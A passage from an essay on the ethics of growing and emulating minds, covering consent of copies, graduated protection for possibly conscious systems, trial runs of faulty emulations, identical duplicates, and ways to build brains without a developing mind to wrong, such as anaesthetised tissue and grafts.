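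Competition would also start too late for a developing system, which has no income and can't sign a contract. Chomanski recognises this problem with emulations of cats and dogs, and suggests letting other people sue on an animal emulation's behalf and keep part of the damages, though he admits they would then profit from finding abuse. The same could work for tissue, but a court would still have to decide what counted as harming it.

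### Graduated protection for systems that might be conscious

Wolfson responds to the circular problem of testing and consent by proposing to protect systems before anyone has settled whether they are conscious. He borrows this approach from the Talmud, a collection of Jewish law and debate, in which rabbis had to make practical rulings about sleeping people, young children and animals without agreeing on a theory of their minds.

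He sorts systems into three tiers by their behaviour. Systems that show no signs of inner experience get the protection we give equipment. Those that show distress or consistent preferences, or refer to themselves, get further assessment and graduated protection. Those that are known or strongly presumed to be conscious come under ordinary research ethics.

The further assessment scores a system on its ability to act by itself, affect its surroundings, use information, reason about right and wrong, and anticipate the future. Researchers then rate its autonomy and need for protection from 1 to 5. Wolfson imagines an AI system that shows distress when it receives no input. It scores 4 for knowledge and reasoning but only 2 for acting by itself, so he gives it 2 for autonomy and 4 for protection. Its preferences would count, but an outside advocate would make most decisions, guided by its interests.

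At the lowest level of autonomy, the advocate makes every decision, and research may go ahead only if it clearly benefits the system or its class. Allowing research that benefits only the class is too permissive for a guardian, because an experiment could help thousands of later systems without helping the one subjected to it.

Wolfson doesn't think researchers should treat every "no" as a refusal, because a safety filter can also produce one. He wants evidence that the system is refusing for its own sake. But he would require an advocate even when a system agrees, and would suspend the research if its refusals suggested that it was becoming able to consent. It would be reasonable to be even more cautious about refusals, because ignoring a real one may mean torturing someone, which is worse than losing an experiment over a meaningless one. Researchers can still investigate the refusal in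 ways that don't hurt the system.

The scheme works much better for an emulation that can talk than for tissue. Wolfson admits that a conscious system with no means of expressing itself would get no protection, but he thinks such cases are rare. He points out that even meditators need years of training to separate what they feel from how they behave. But tissue in a dish lacks the face and limbs that meditators have, so its silence is much weaker evidence about what it feels.

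Wolfson's preferred sign of consciousness doesn't transfer well to organoids either. He cites experiments at McGill University in which volunteers deprived of sensory input hallucinated and became very distressed, and argues that distress without any input would be strong evidence of consciousness in an AI system. But neurons in organoids start firing without input early in development, and nobody knows how to tell distress from an ordinary burst of activity. Wolfson says that organoids should make us uneasy, since we may be keeping human neural tissue in permanent sensory deprivation, but most of them would probably count as equipment under his tiers.

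### Approval that somebody designed

The person who wakes up can now agree to medical tests, let researchers publish her memories or ask to be left alone. She can also forgive the laboratory, but she can't give it permission for something it has already done. If a surgeon operates without asking, the patient may be delighted with the result and decide not to sue, but the surgeon still operated without consent. She also can't forgive anyone on behalf of an earlier occupant.

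Her approval might still be evidence that the laboratory treated her well. The strength of that evidence depends on whether she would have approved even if the laboratory had wronged her. The numbers in the table are invented, and we start by assuming that the laboratory was equally likely to have treated her well or wronged her.

| | Ordinary person | Mind designed to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she approves if the laboratory treated her well | 90% | 99% |
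| Chance that she approves if it wronged her | 30% | 97% |
| Chance that it treated her well, once she approves | 75% | 51% |
| Chance that it wronged her, once she complains | 88% | 75% |

The designed mind's approval barely changes our estimate, because she would almost certainly have approved either way. A complaint from her would still be informative. A laboratory, though, would be tempted to quote her gratitude in its publicity and treat any resentment as a fault in the copy.

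The closer a laboratory comes to choosing a mind's opinions, the less it learns by asking what those opinions are. Parents also shape their children's opinions, and we don't ignore everyone who reports a happy childhood. But most of those people have also met other families, and their parents couldn't set their answers directly.

The grown-brain laboratory could unintentionally produce designed approval. People who volunteer to have their minds reproduced presumably like the idea, and an accurate copy would wake up with the same enthusiasm. That enthusiasm would have formed before the copy had spent a day in her new body, and perhaps for reasons that no longer apply, such as the donor's hope that he would survive. Her answer would mean more after a year or two, if she had independent advice and could say no without losing her home or power supply. The laboratory couldn't get an unbiased answer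 sooner by removing the enthusiasm from the recording, because it would then have chosen that opinion for her too.

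## Copying a mind: trial runs, partial copies and duplicates

The donor in the grown-brain example signs a consent form before anyone records his brain. Whoever wakes up with his memories will remember signing it, although she did not exist apart from him at the time. The laboratory may have to run many faulty versions before one works, and it could then make a hundred copies of that one. The questions this raises are easiest to follow with a whole brain emulation, because a computer can start, stop and duplicate it.

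### What today's copies contain

An organoid grown from a patient's cells is only a genetic copy, with the patient's DNA but none of the patient's memories. A structural copy reproduces the connections between neurons, and a state copy also includes their current settings.

Genes leave much of a nervous system's structure undetermined. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes genetically identical fruit flies that keep their own habits for days, such as a tendency to turn left. Even in a worm with about 300 neurons, up to half of the connections can differ between individuals of the same age.

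Much of a nervous system's activity also can't be predicted from its structure. Researchers activated single neurons in worms and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

Nobody has made a state copy of any animal. The table shows how far researchers had got by September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

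| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | What models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (about 300 neurons) | About ten complete maps | About half of the neurons at once | Crawl in a zigzag in a virtual body |
| Zebrafish larva (about 100,000) | Whole brain scanned, with people still correcting the tracing | About 80 per cent of the brain, roughly once a second | Hold position in a current, using a simplified circuit |
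| Fruit fly (about 140,000) | Complete maps of adult brains | Most of the brain, but not neuron by neuron | Predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse (tens of millions) | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million neurons in the cortex | Reproduce small pieces of cortex |

The zebrafish recordings take one reading a second, which misses most of the detail because some of the fish's neurons fire 40 to 50 times a second in bursts. A state copy would also need both the wiring and the activity of the same individual. Such data are very rare, partly because researchers can map the wiring only after the animal is dead.

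### The "uploaded" flies of 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited system than the announcement suggested. Software passes signals back and forth between a published model of the fly's brain and a virtual body every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but the system uses only a handful. The team manually set how strongly these neurons affect the virtual body, and separate programs trained to imitate real flies move the legs. By the team's account, the system also largely lacks learning.

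In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation objects that such a body can make almost any signal, even the output of a random number generator, look like behaviour. The foundation wants brain emulation to succeed, so it has no obvious reason to play the result down. *The digital sphinx* supports the objection by showing that a deliberately absurd model of a brain and body also produced lifelike fly behaviour after training.

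Even with a perfect body, the brain model would not be a state copy. It gives every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure each cell's own (Troitsky Variant, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?*, 2026). The model still predicted which neurons would trigger certain movements, and some of the predictions held when researchers activated those neurons in living flies. But those predictions are about flies in general, and the model contains no record of what any particular fly had learned.

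More demonstrations followed in September, after scientists released a map of a male fly's central nervous system. People connected models based on the map to video games, and one Reddit user suggested that they were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that these models are not conscious. He seems right about the demonstrations he examined. For example, the model that played the music game Beat Saber had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what the fly was supposed to see. The worry would be harder to dismiss for a model that learned and reacted as a particular fly does.

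### Where an unfinished copy would be active

To emulate a brain, builders would first record as much of its activity as they could while its owner was alive, then follow the steps in the table.

| Step | What the builders do | Is any part of the copy active? |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Preserve the dead brain, slice it and photograph the slices | No |
| Reconstruct | Trace the neurons through the images and correct mistakes | No |
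| Set parameters | Adjust neurons and connections until the model's activity matches the recordings | Yes, usually in parts and many times over |
| Run | Start the whole model and connect it to a body or virtual surroundings | Yes |
| Compare | Test its activity and behaviour against the original's | Yes |
| Correct | Change the model and start it again | Yes, once the new version runs |

A worm model called BAAIWorm is a small-scale example of this process. Its builders checked models of five individual neurons against recordings from living cells. They then joined 136 neurons and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from worms. They also tested the effect of removing parts of the neurons and some of the connections, and the virtual worm no longer moved forward properly.

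It's hard to believe that anyone was hurt by this. But Zanichelli and colleagues want future emulations to pass tests of how they respond to deliberate disturbances. This is good scientific practice, because a model can match ordinary activity for the wrong reasons. If the model were a copy of a person, though, the same test could mean damaging someone's brain to see how she reacts.

The early versions would also be partial copies. Builders might run one circuit, then a region, then most of the brain, and nobody could say with confidence when experience began, because theories of consciousness disagree about which parts of the brain are needed for it.

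### Why a faulty copy might suffer

A faulty copy of a living brain could be in states that the original never experienced, because only the original has been shown to work at least well enough to keep its owner alive.

*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. If the tracing software misses connections, the copy's memories may be lost or distorted. A computer also has to run the model in small time steps, and steps that are too long make neurons fire together when they shouldn't. Over time, a low-fidelity emulation might be prone to mental disorders, including some that don't occur in nature.

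A copy without lungs might also receive no signal that it was breathing and feel that it was suffocating. A pain pathway might stay active with no injury to heal. The copy couldn't tell its builders about either problem if they hadn't yet connected the part of the model that controls speech.

Serious faults might also make experience less likely, as a seizure often does, and a badly wrong model may produce only random activity or none at all. The most worrying versions would therefore be those accurate enough to feel something but not to feel as the original did. Builders would have to make such versions before reaching a good copy, unless they got everything right on the first try.

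### Tests, fidelity and cost

Linssen and Koene, of the Carboncopies Foundation, assume that emulation will succeed and ask how good a copy has to be. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation corresponds to the original person. Higher fidelity requires more resources. For example, halving the simulation's time step typically doubles the computing, so shortening it from one millisecond to an eighth of a millisecond would take eight times as much.

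They propose a large set of tests to help builders decide what to leave out. Some would compare firing patterns. Others would be psychological, using mazes, memory tasks and questions about events only the original would remember. They suggest testing the copy immediately after the upload, before life as an emulation changes her. They think passing every test would not prove that a copy was faithful.

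The tests are a sensible way to save money, but they create an ethical problem because builders have to run some settings that fail to find the cheapest ones that work. With ten settings and three options for each, trying every combination would take 3¹⁰, or 59,049, runs. Engineers can search more efficiently, but even a good search would involve many failures.

Fidelity also differs from well-being. On Linssen and Koene's account, a copy of someone with dyslexia should be dyslexic too. By the same reasoning, a copy of someone in chronic pain would be fully faithful only if she was also in pain. Removing the pain would probably be kind, but the builders would then be designing her as well as copying her.

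### A thousand trial runs

Imagine that a laboratory runs 1,000 unfinished versions of an emulation for one minute each, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that they are sentient. Both the length of the runs and the chance are invented. The expected amount of experience is:

1,000 runs × 1 minute × 0.1 = 100 minutes, or about 1.7 hours

This average can be misleading because the versions are much alike, so probably either nearly all of them are sentient or nearly none are. In that case there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody feels anything and a 10 per cent chance of almost 17 hours of experience. A laboratory that would accept 1.7 hours of discomfort might hesitate over a 10 per cent chance of ten times as much.

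The result also depends heavily on choices that an engineer might not think of as ethical.

| Invented case | Expected hours of experience |
|---|---|
| 1,000 runs of one minute | 1.7 |
| The same, with a 1 per cent chance of sentience | 0.17 |
| All 59,049 combinations of settings | 98 |
| 1,000 runs at 100 times normal speed | 167 |

In the last row, 100 minutes pass for the emulation during each minute in the laboratory. Linssen and Koene point out that builders with enough computing power could easily speed up an emulation, and impatient researchers would want to.

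These figures don't measure whether the experience is bad. An hour of mild confusion matters less than a minute of agony, and nobody has a good estimate of how often faulty copies would be in agony.

In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), the philosopher Anders Sandberg suggests a rule that doesn't require a probability. Under his principle of assuming the most, we should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the animal it copies and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the care that a laboratory owes a real mouse. Researchers could borrow existing rules for animal experiments, and they could also give an emulation a perfect painkiller by blocking activity in the parts of the model that produce pain.

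Sandberg's reason is that treating a model of a mouse like a real mouse wastes some effort if the model feels nothing, but failing to do so could be cruel if it can feel. This is persuasive when the precautions take little effort, but less so if they delay work that would spare live animals, because a real mouse is much more likely to suffer than an early model of one.

The analogy also works better for a finished emulation than for a trial run. A faulty model of a mouse might feel worse than any healthy mouse, so the laboratory should compare it to a mouse with an unknown brain injury. A faulty copy of a human would be comparable to a patient with a brain injury, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment that caused 1,000 unexplained brain injuries.

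### Whether the original's consent binds the copy

Suppose a woman called Ruth signs a form on Monday. It allows a laboratory to scan her without harming her, run a copy for a week of tests and then delete it. On Tuesday Ruth goes home. The copy wakes up, remembers signing the form and says she wants to live.

The laboratory could reply that the copy agreed to this, since she remembers reading the form and only Ruth could have spoken for her on Monday. Parfit's case of a man whose brain halves are transplanted into his two brothers gives this reply some support. If only one transplant had worked, the man would have survived, and Parfit thought a second success could hardly turn survival into death. If Ruth is related to the copy in the way that matters for survival, she may have had nearly as much right to decide what would happen to the copy on Tuesday as to decide what would happen to herself.

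But Ruth couldn't have bound herself in this way either. Volunteers can normally withdraw from research, and an agreement to be killed next week has no force once the person changes her mind. The copy can withdraw her consent if she is Ruth, and never gave it if she is somebody else. Either way, the laboratory has to take her refusal seriously, so Ruth's signature could justify at most waking the copy.

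Whether it justifies even that depends on what Ruth thought she was agreeing to. If she signed because she expected to be the one who went home, she accepted a risk on behalf of someone else. The arrangement would be fairer if she had been willing to wake up as either of them, as two friends might draw lots for a dangerous job. The form could ask whether she would still sign if she knew she would wake up as the copy. She might answer sincerely and still be wrong, because people are bad at predicting how they will feel when they face death.

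Trial versions are in a weaker position than a finished copy. A version with gaps in her memory might not know about the form Ruth signed, and might be too confused to refuse. That form would then resemble the instructions people write in case they develop dementia. Doctors give such instructions a lot of weight, but we would be reluctant to use them to justify leaving a frightened patient in distress. The laboratory could at least agree with Ruth beforehand on which signs of distress would make it stop.

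### Whether identical copies count separately

Suppose the laboratory now runs two copies of Ruth on separate computers and gives them exactly the same inputs, so that they have the same thoughts at the same time. We might say that two people are each having an experience, or that one experience is happening in two places.

In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent imagines that several 21-year-olds are about to die, and that we can scan their brains and give them good emulated lives. We can emulate many different people once each, or one of them, Alice, many times. The emulations are sealed off from the world and from each other, and every Alice lives exactly the same life. If each life has value V, then N lives are worth N × V whichever we choose. We should then emulate only Alice, because that requires just one scan.

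Kent finds this hard to accept. He calls the view that the extra Alices add nothing "replication futility", and the view that they add less than different people would "replication inferiority". In support of futility, he notes that if experience depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing might make no difference. It also isn't obvious how to count the machines, since we could imagine splitting every wire in a computer down the middle and calling the result two computers. Inferiority needs a weaker assumption, and one reason for it is that giving Alice a thousand lives and everyone else none seems unjust.

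The fact that we enjoy an eleventh orange less than the first does not show that an eleventh Alice is worth less. We tire of oranges because we eat them all ourselves, whereas nobody meets all the Alices and no Alice remembers another.

Nick Bostrom takes the opposite view about experience in *Quantity of Experience* (2006), arguing that two brains in the same state have two experiences. If the universe is big enough, every experience that a human brain could have is probably already happening somewhere. In that case, if identical experiences counted as one, torturing someone would add no suffering to the universe, which is very hard to believe.

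Bostrom's argument shows that we need to be careful about which experiences we treat as worthless when repeated, though it doesn't refute Kent, who allows that the second Alice might have experiences of her own that add no value. Suppose a trial version of Ruth spends a minute in agony, and a technician runs the same minute again to check a reading. I doubt that many people would call the second run harmless. Variety is part of what makes a collection of good lives valuable, so repeating a good life may add little. But pain is bad for whoever feels it, even if someone else has felt exactly the same pain. A laboratory should therefore count every trial run that might hurt, even if the runs are identical.

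### How the answer changes as copies diverge

Real copies would rarely stay identical for long. Kent imagines that one Alice briefly sees a single dot in a slightly different shade. He concludes that near-duplicates should count for almost as little as exact ones, because it would be odd if such a tiny difference made a worthless duplicate's life valuable.

This works for two copies but gets harder with many. Suppose each extra copy adds a fraction d of a life's value, where d is 0 for an exact duplicate and 1 for a completely different person:

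Total value = V × (1 + (N − 1) × d)

With 1,000 copies and a d of 0.01, the total is about 11 lives. With a billion copies and a d of one in a million, it is about 1,001 lives, even though nobody could notice the differences between the copies. Someone who shares Kent's intuition therefore has to give each near-duplicate less value as the copies accumulate. Kent doesn't settle how to measure the difference between two lives, and he warns strongly against applying the idea to people alive today, because it could be used to excuse treating some groups as interchangeable.

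Deletion raises the separate question of what a particular copy loses. The table assumes that the laboratory deletes one copy of Ruth while another carries on, and that people survive through their memories, character and plans.

| Time since the copies split | What only this copy has | What deleting her destroys |
|---|---|---|
| She has never run | Nothing | A file that could have become someone |
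| She has run exactly in step with the other | No memories of her own | Possibly a second stream of experience |
| One hour | An hour of memories | About as much as a drug that erased the hour |
| One year | Friendships, opinions and plans | Much of what matters in a person's life |
| Twenty years | A life of her own | As much as killing any other adult |

On this view, the other Ruth preserves almost everything the hour-old copy cares about. McMahan would disagree, since he requires the same working brain matter to continue. If a similar requirement applies to computers, deleting the copy after an hour takes away her whole future, just as it would take away Ruth's.

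In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that people can copy a program, rewind it or restore it after deleting it, but can't do any of this with a human being. He suggests that this difference may be part of what makes a human life special. If a laboratory saved a copy of Ruth every night and always restored her after an accident, she would lose at most a day.

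However, a backup benefits her only if someone is likely to run it. If the laboratory deletes her and never runs the backup, she gets no more life than if it had destroyed the backup too. Aaronson's point also gives a laboratory no general excuse to hurt a copy it can rewind, because the copy still suffered even if its memory of the pain is erased.

Deleting a copy early may destroy less, but the plan to delete it can make the copies diverge. Once one Ruth learns that the laboratory intends to switch her off, she has a fear that the other does not, and a reason to ask for more time.

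## Building methods that leave no developing mind to wrong

Many of the problems with overwriting and trial runs would disappear if no mind existed until the finished one woke up. The laboratory in the grown-brain example could try to keep its tissue silent or anaesthetised until month 12, or leave out whatever is needed for feeling. It could also add new tissue to an existing person's brain instead of growing a separate one. The builders of an emulation could test its parts one at a time.

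### Growing tissue in silence

Neural tissue normally starts firing long before anyone trains it. If a laboratory could prevent this, the tissue would presumably feel nothing, and the laboratory could give it the donor's neural organisation before it first fired. The laboratory would then be building a mind without overwriting an existing one. This depends on whether a brain can grow properly without activity, which biologists have tested in animals.

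In 2000, Matthijs Verhage and his colleagues described mice bred to lack Munc18-1, a protein that neurons need to release neurotransmitters. The neurons never passed a chemical signal across a synapse, yet the brains assembled normally, with layers, bundles of axons and synapses of the usual shape. Then neurons began to die throughout the brain. The team concluded that a brain can form its connections without transmitter release but needs it to keep them.

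Later work suggests that the neurons may have died from losing the protein rather than from the lack of synaptic transmission. *Dysregulation of Synaptic and Developmental Transcriptomic/Proteomic Profiles upon Depletion of MUNC18-1* reports that neurons without the protein die before they form synapses, and so before synaptic transmission would normally begin. The researchers found abnormal levels of 399 proteins in these neurons and doubt that a lack of synaptic activity was the cause. In *Munc13-1 and Munc18-1 together prevent NSF-dependent de-priming of synaptic vesicles*, neurons given a related protein instead survived and looked normal, although their transmission was severely reduced.

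In *Assembly of Excitatory Synapses in the Absence of Glutamatergic Neurotransmission*, Sando, Bushong and colleagues (2017) studied neurons in the mouse hippocampus that had developed with almost no glutamate release. The neurons had most of their usual wiring, but some had smaller dendritic trees (the branches that receive signals) or made fewer contacts.

Verhage's mice, which lacked Munc18-1, died too early to show whether their brains' wiring worked. *The role of snare proteins in cortical development* explains that such mice die around birth because signals from their nerves to the heart and lungs are faulty. Tissue grown in a tank would not need a heart or lungs, but a laboratory would still want to know whether a brain that developed without synaptic transmission could function.

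Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, tested this in zebrafish. They kept embryos in tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks the sodium channels neurons use to spike, from 36 hours after fertilisation until the sixth day. This covered the period when the nervous system forms and started before the neurons would normally become active. They then washed out the drug and showed the fish moving stripes, which a healthy larva turns to follow. This reflex keeps the larva in place in a stream.

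| Time since the researchers removed the drug | Turns in the correct direction (median) |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 hour | 55% |
| 2 hours | 75% |
| 6 hours | 89% |
| 24 hours | 93% |
| Normally raised fish | 96% |

The fish probably improved slowly because the drug was wearing off, rather than because they were learning during those hours. The researchers kept them in the dark between tests, and imaged the brains of three fish as they came out of the anaesthetic for the first time. If the neurons had needed practice, they should have responded to any movement at first and only later distinguished left from right. But they became responsive to movement and selective for direction at about the same rate. Fish that had spent only an hour in the drug recovered in the same way, but faster.

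The fish had hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders, and they swam less than half as often as normal fish. Barabási and colleagues think these physical defects probably contributed to the reduced swimming, but they do not rule out an effect of the missing neural activity.

Neither experiment made a brain completely silent. The mice's neurons could presumably still spike, although they could not pass the signal on. The fish's neurons could not spike, but they still released a little transmitter at random and had calcium signals, which Barabási and colleagues think are probably essential for development.

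A human cortex is also a much harder case than a reflex that every zebrafish shares, because genes don't record what a person has learned. Barabási and colleagues accept that animals need activity to adjust their circuits once they start interacting with the world. The laboratory would also have to maintain the block for nine months, nearly 70 times as long as the researchers did.

Tissue silenced by the drug would still form its own connections, since the fish woke up with working circuits. The laboratory would have to change those connections to match the donor's, and the drug would prevent it from doing so by stimulation.

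If the laboratory found another way, whether it deprived the tissue of anything would depend on whether potential matters morally. On Marquis's account, the silent tissue may already have a future to lose, provided the laboratory could have let it wake up and develop a mind of its own. McMahan's account implies that the tissue loses nothing. Someone who agrees with McMahan could still object to the design of the person who wakes up, but not on behalf of anyone who existed in the tissue earlier.

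### Growing tissue under anaesthetic

A laboratory could give the tissue an ordinary anaesthetic instead of blocking every spike. Prindle Institute's *The Ethics of Cell Cultured Brains* describes how Nenad Sestan's team at Yale kept cells from dead brains active, in some cases for weeks. It quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who thought "it would be best if this tissue were anesthetized".

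Koch was discussing tissue from brains that had already developed, so his remark doesn't show that he would anaesthetise every organoid. In slides for the Allen Institute, he wrote that, as of 2020, there was no reason to believe organoids were conscious. But Upworthy Science's *Biologists are Growing Mini-Brains. What If They Become Conscious?* quotes his warning that more brain-like organoids would be more likely to feel pain and distress.

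Anaesthetic is an easy precaution in a short experiment, but it may damage tissue that is still growing. In 2003, Vesna Jevtovic-Todorovic and her colleagues gave week-old rats a common combination of anaesthetics for six hours. Neurons died in many parts of the brain, and the rats later had difficulty learning. Since 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration has warned that long or repeated anaesthesia may affect brain development in children under three.

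Brief exposure seems much safer. In a trial of babies having hernia operations, those who had just under an hour of general anaesthetic did as well in intelligence tests at age five as those who stayed awake with a regional anaesthetic. But the laboratory growing a brain would have to keep it anaesthetised for nine months, more than a thousand times as long as the rats were.

Any damage from the drug would affect the person who later wakes up, so the laboratory would be putting her at risk to protect an earlier mind that may never have existed. Whether this is reasonable depends on how likely the tissue is to suffer without the drug and how much harm the drug does, and nobody has measured either in tissue like this.

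The anaesthetic might not prevent experience. General anaesthetics change how neurons fire without silencing them all, and people can dream under ketamine. Anaesthetists sometimes use a cuff to keep muscle relaxant out of a patient's forearm, so the hand can still move. Some patients who seem unconscious then squeeze a hand when asked, and most don't remember it afterwards. The tissue can't respond in this way, and the person who wakes up will remember the donor's life instead of what happened in the tank.

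Theories of consciousness also differ on how quiet neurons must be to prevent experience. According to integrated information theory, neurons that are silent but able to fire can still contribute to an experience, while neurons that can't fire contribute nothing. On that theory, a drug like tricaine should end experience, but one that only reduced the neurons' activity might not. According to workspace theory, stopping activity from spreading across the brain would be enough.

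### Leaving out what feeling needs

A laboratory could let neural tissue fire but leave out a structure that experience requires. To identify that structure, it would first have to decide which theory of experience to trust.

| What the laboratory leaves out | Why this might prevent feeling | What the system would lack |
|---|---|---|
| A brainstem | Feeling may originate there | Control of arousal and sleep |
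| Long-range connections across the cortex | Workspace theory says consciousness depends on them | The ability to share information between regions |
| Loops that carry signals back to earlier neurons | Integrated information theory says a one-way network has no experience | Most of the cortex's normal workings |

To be safe on all three views, the laboratory would have to leave out nearly everything that makes the tissue brain-like. *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* (McKeown, 2023) describes a similar problem in medicine. The simpler an organoid is, the less likely it is to suffer, but the less researchers can learn from it about human suffering. For example, researchers studying post-traumatic stress disorder can measure a stress hormone in organoids, but they learn little from this about what the disorder feels like.

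McKeown considers a plan to create conscious organoids deliberately and find out what makes them conscious, so that later researchers could avoid creating more. He rejects it, partly because some treatments may require tissue that can suffer. He would accept the risk of causing suffering because better treatments could relieve so much human suffering. This argument gives much weaker support to the grown-brain laboratory, whose project might benefit only one donor.

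The laboratory couldn't leave the structures out permanently either, because the donor could feel. It could grow the cortex and brainstem in separate tanks and join them in month 12. This would work if feeling requires a brainstem, but if integrated information theory is right, the cortex might have had experiences before they were joined.

WYSO's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that Pașca's group deliberately left some important types of brain cell out of its September 2026 mouse study. The group also ended the experiments when the human cells were about six months old, before those cells could form a connection that researchers regard as a hallmark of consciousness. Nita Farahany, who served on the study's external ethics board, agrees with this choice. She also asks whether an animal that is on its way to becoming conscious already has interests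 or rights.

Some people would object to impairing a system even if doing so reduced suffering. The philosopher Paul Thompson discusses chickens born blind, which seem to mind crowding less than sighted ones. Breeding only blind chickens might reduce suffering, but many people think it would be wrong to adapt the birds to bad conditions instead of improving the conditions.

That objection is strongest when the animal still has a life that can go well or badly, as a blind chicken does. It is harder to apply to an isolated piece of cortex, because if the tissue feels nothing and was never going to have a brainstem, leaving one out wrongs nobody.

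The more serious danger is that the system can still suffer even when the laboratory omits a structure. Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, argues that we can't assume Pașca's mice stopped feeling pain just because they lost most of their cortex, since deeper structures may also contribute to pain. The mice pulled away from heat and touch much as ordinary mice did, but this doesn't show whether the pain felt the same.

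Lavazza also worries that such an animal might still be able to suffer but lose the usual ways of showing it. The mice with human grafts spent less time in the middle of a darkened chamber than either comparison group did, and researchers often treat this as a possible sign of anxiety. Researchers could at least watch how these mice behaved, which they could not do with the grown-brain tissue because it would have no body.

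He would count the creation of the impaired animals as part of the experiment's harm. The researchers also killed most of the littermates with a normal cortex to reduce competition for food and care. Growing impaired tissue in a tank would avoid killing littermates, but the tissue might still suffer unnoticed.

### Adding tissue to a living brain

The neuroscientist Jean Hébert has proposed replacing ageing cortex a little at a time with young tissue grown from stem cells, a method that doesn't begin with a separate brain. After each operation, the rest of the brain would have time to connect with the new tissue and shift functions to it. He points to people with slow-growing brain tumours, whose language ability can move to another part of the cortex as the tumour spreads. In 2024 he joined ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, to pursue this kind of repair.

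Adding new neural tissue to a person who already exists is morally attractive because she can consent to the operation, tell the surgeons how she feels, and stop after any step. If the tissue became part of her mind, it would have no mind of its own to displace.

Nobody has rebuilt a person's cortex in this way, but animal experiments show that human tissue can connect with another brain. Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) put human organoids into newborn rats in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*. The Transmitter's *Human cortical organoids forge functional circuits in rat brains* reports that the neurons matured further than they do in a dish, joined the rats' circuits and influenced their behaviour. In Lius's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*, Hank Greely explains that touching a rat's whiskers could make the human cells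 fire.

The 2026 mouse study used far more tissue. According to WYSO, the researchers removed about 14 million mouse neurons and added about 4 million human ones. IBTimes Australia's *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue* reports that after about three months the human tissue made up more than 90 per cent of the cortex's volume, and its axons reached the spinal cord in the neck. Compared with mice that had lost their cortex and received no graft, these mice did better at memory tasks and got on better with other mice.

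This suggests that the human tissue was useful, but not necessarily that it had taken over the work of a cortex. It might, for example, have released chemicals that helped the remaining mouse neurons. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, the organoid researcher Simon Schäfer says the study shows that the graft integrated anatomically, but not that it integrated functionally. Mouse and human neurons connected with each other, but the graft's activity still resembled that of immature tissue.

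Whether the graft was working as part of the mouse's brain matters morally, because a graft that belongs to its host's mind adds no second subject. But a large, active graft with a good blood supply and few working connections might become an island of awareness in its host's brain. A human patient could report her own pain but wouldn't know about an experience that occurred only in the graft. Grafting small pieces would make such separate experiences less likely, because each piece would contain little tissue that could support them.

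The experiments are also weaker evidence for treating adults than they appear. Human neurons develop at least 20 times more slowly than a mouse's, so the animal's own neurons usually form connections first. Pașca's team avoided this competition by using newborn mice that had almost no cortex, but an adult patient's remaining neurons would already be connected. H. Isaac Chen, a neurosurgeon at the University of Pennsylvania, told Live Science that the cortex is a smaller part of a mouse's brain and that mice can get by without it, which people cannot.

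Slow development would slow the whole process. Suppose surgeons replaced the cortex in 20 pieces and each piece needed two years before it could do useful work. The process would take 40 years if they waited for each piece before starting the next.

The patient might also lose memories with each operation, because new tissue doesn't contain the memories that were in the old tissue and the rest of the brain might not be able to restore them. She could go on talking and feeling like herself while her childhood memories gradually disappeared. She could accept that risk for herself, as people do when they agree to epilepsy surgery.

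Gradual replacement might extend the donor's life, but it can't do what the grown-brain laboratory promised, which was to revive him from a recording or produce a second person with his memories.

### Testing an emulation in parts

The builders of an emulation can keep it silent without drugs by not running it. They have to run something to test its settings, but they could run one component at a time.

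The builders might start with a patch of a few thousand neurons, much as work on BAAIWorm started with single neurons. They would feed the patch the signals that reached the same patch in the donor's brain, then check whether its output matched the donor's. They would run the whole model only after every component had passed, to avoid running most of a person's brain with a piece missing.

The method needs recordings of everything that enters and leaves each component, which researchers can't yet make in a person. Components that work individually may also fail when combined, for example because slight delays in many of them add up. Suppose there are 1,000 components, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of working properly in the complete model. The chance that they all work is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Raising each component's chance to 99.99 per cent raises the chance that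 they all work to about 90 per cent.

The first complete run would therefore still be a trial. The builders could run the model for only a fraction of a second, block activity in the parts that produce pain, and compare the results with the donor's recordings before continuing. This could still create someone with a damaged mind, but for a much shorter time and probably far less often than correcting the whole model by trial and error would.

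On some views, testing the parts separately might not prevent experience. In "The Story of a Brain" (1981), the philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagines scientists who keep a man's brain in a bath and stimulate it to give him pleasant experiences. They divide the brain into smaller and smaller pieces, but send each piece the signals it would have received from the others. Eventually every neuron is in its own bath, firing exactly as it would have in the intact brain. If the man's experience is only that pattern of firing, he should still be having it.

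If builders tested every component separately on signals recorded during the same minute of the donor's pain, each part would repeat what it did during that minute. Workspace theory and integrated information theory both imply that the parts would not share an experience, because they would no longer affect one another. Builders who weren't convinced could use recordings made when the donor was not in pain.

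## The rules in force and the points at which work should stop

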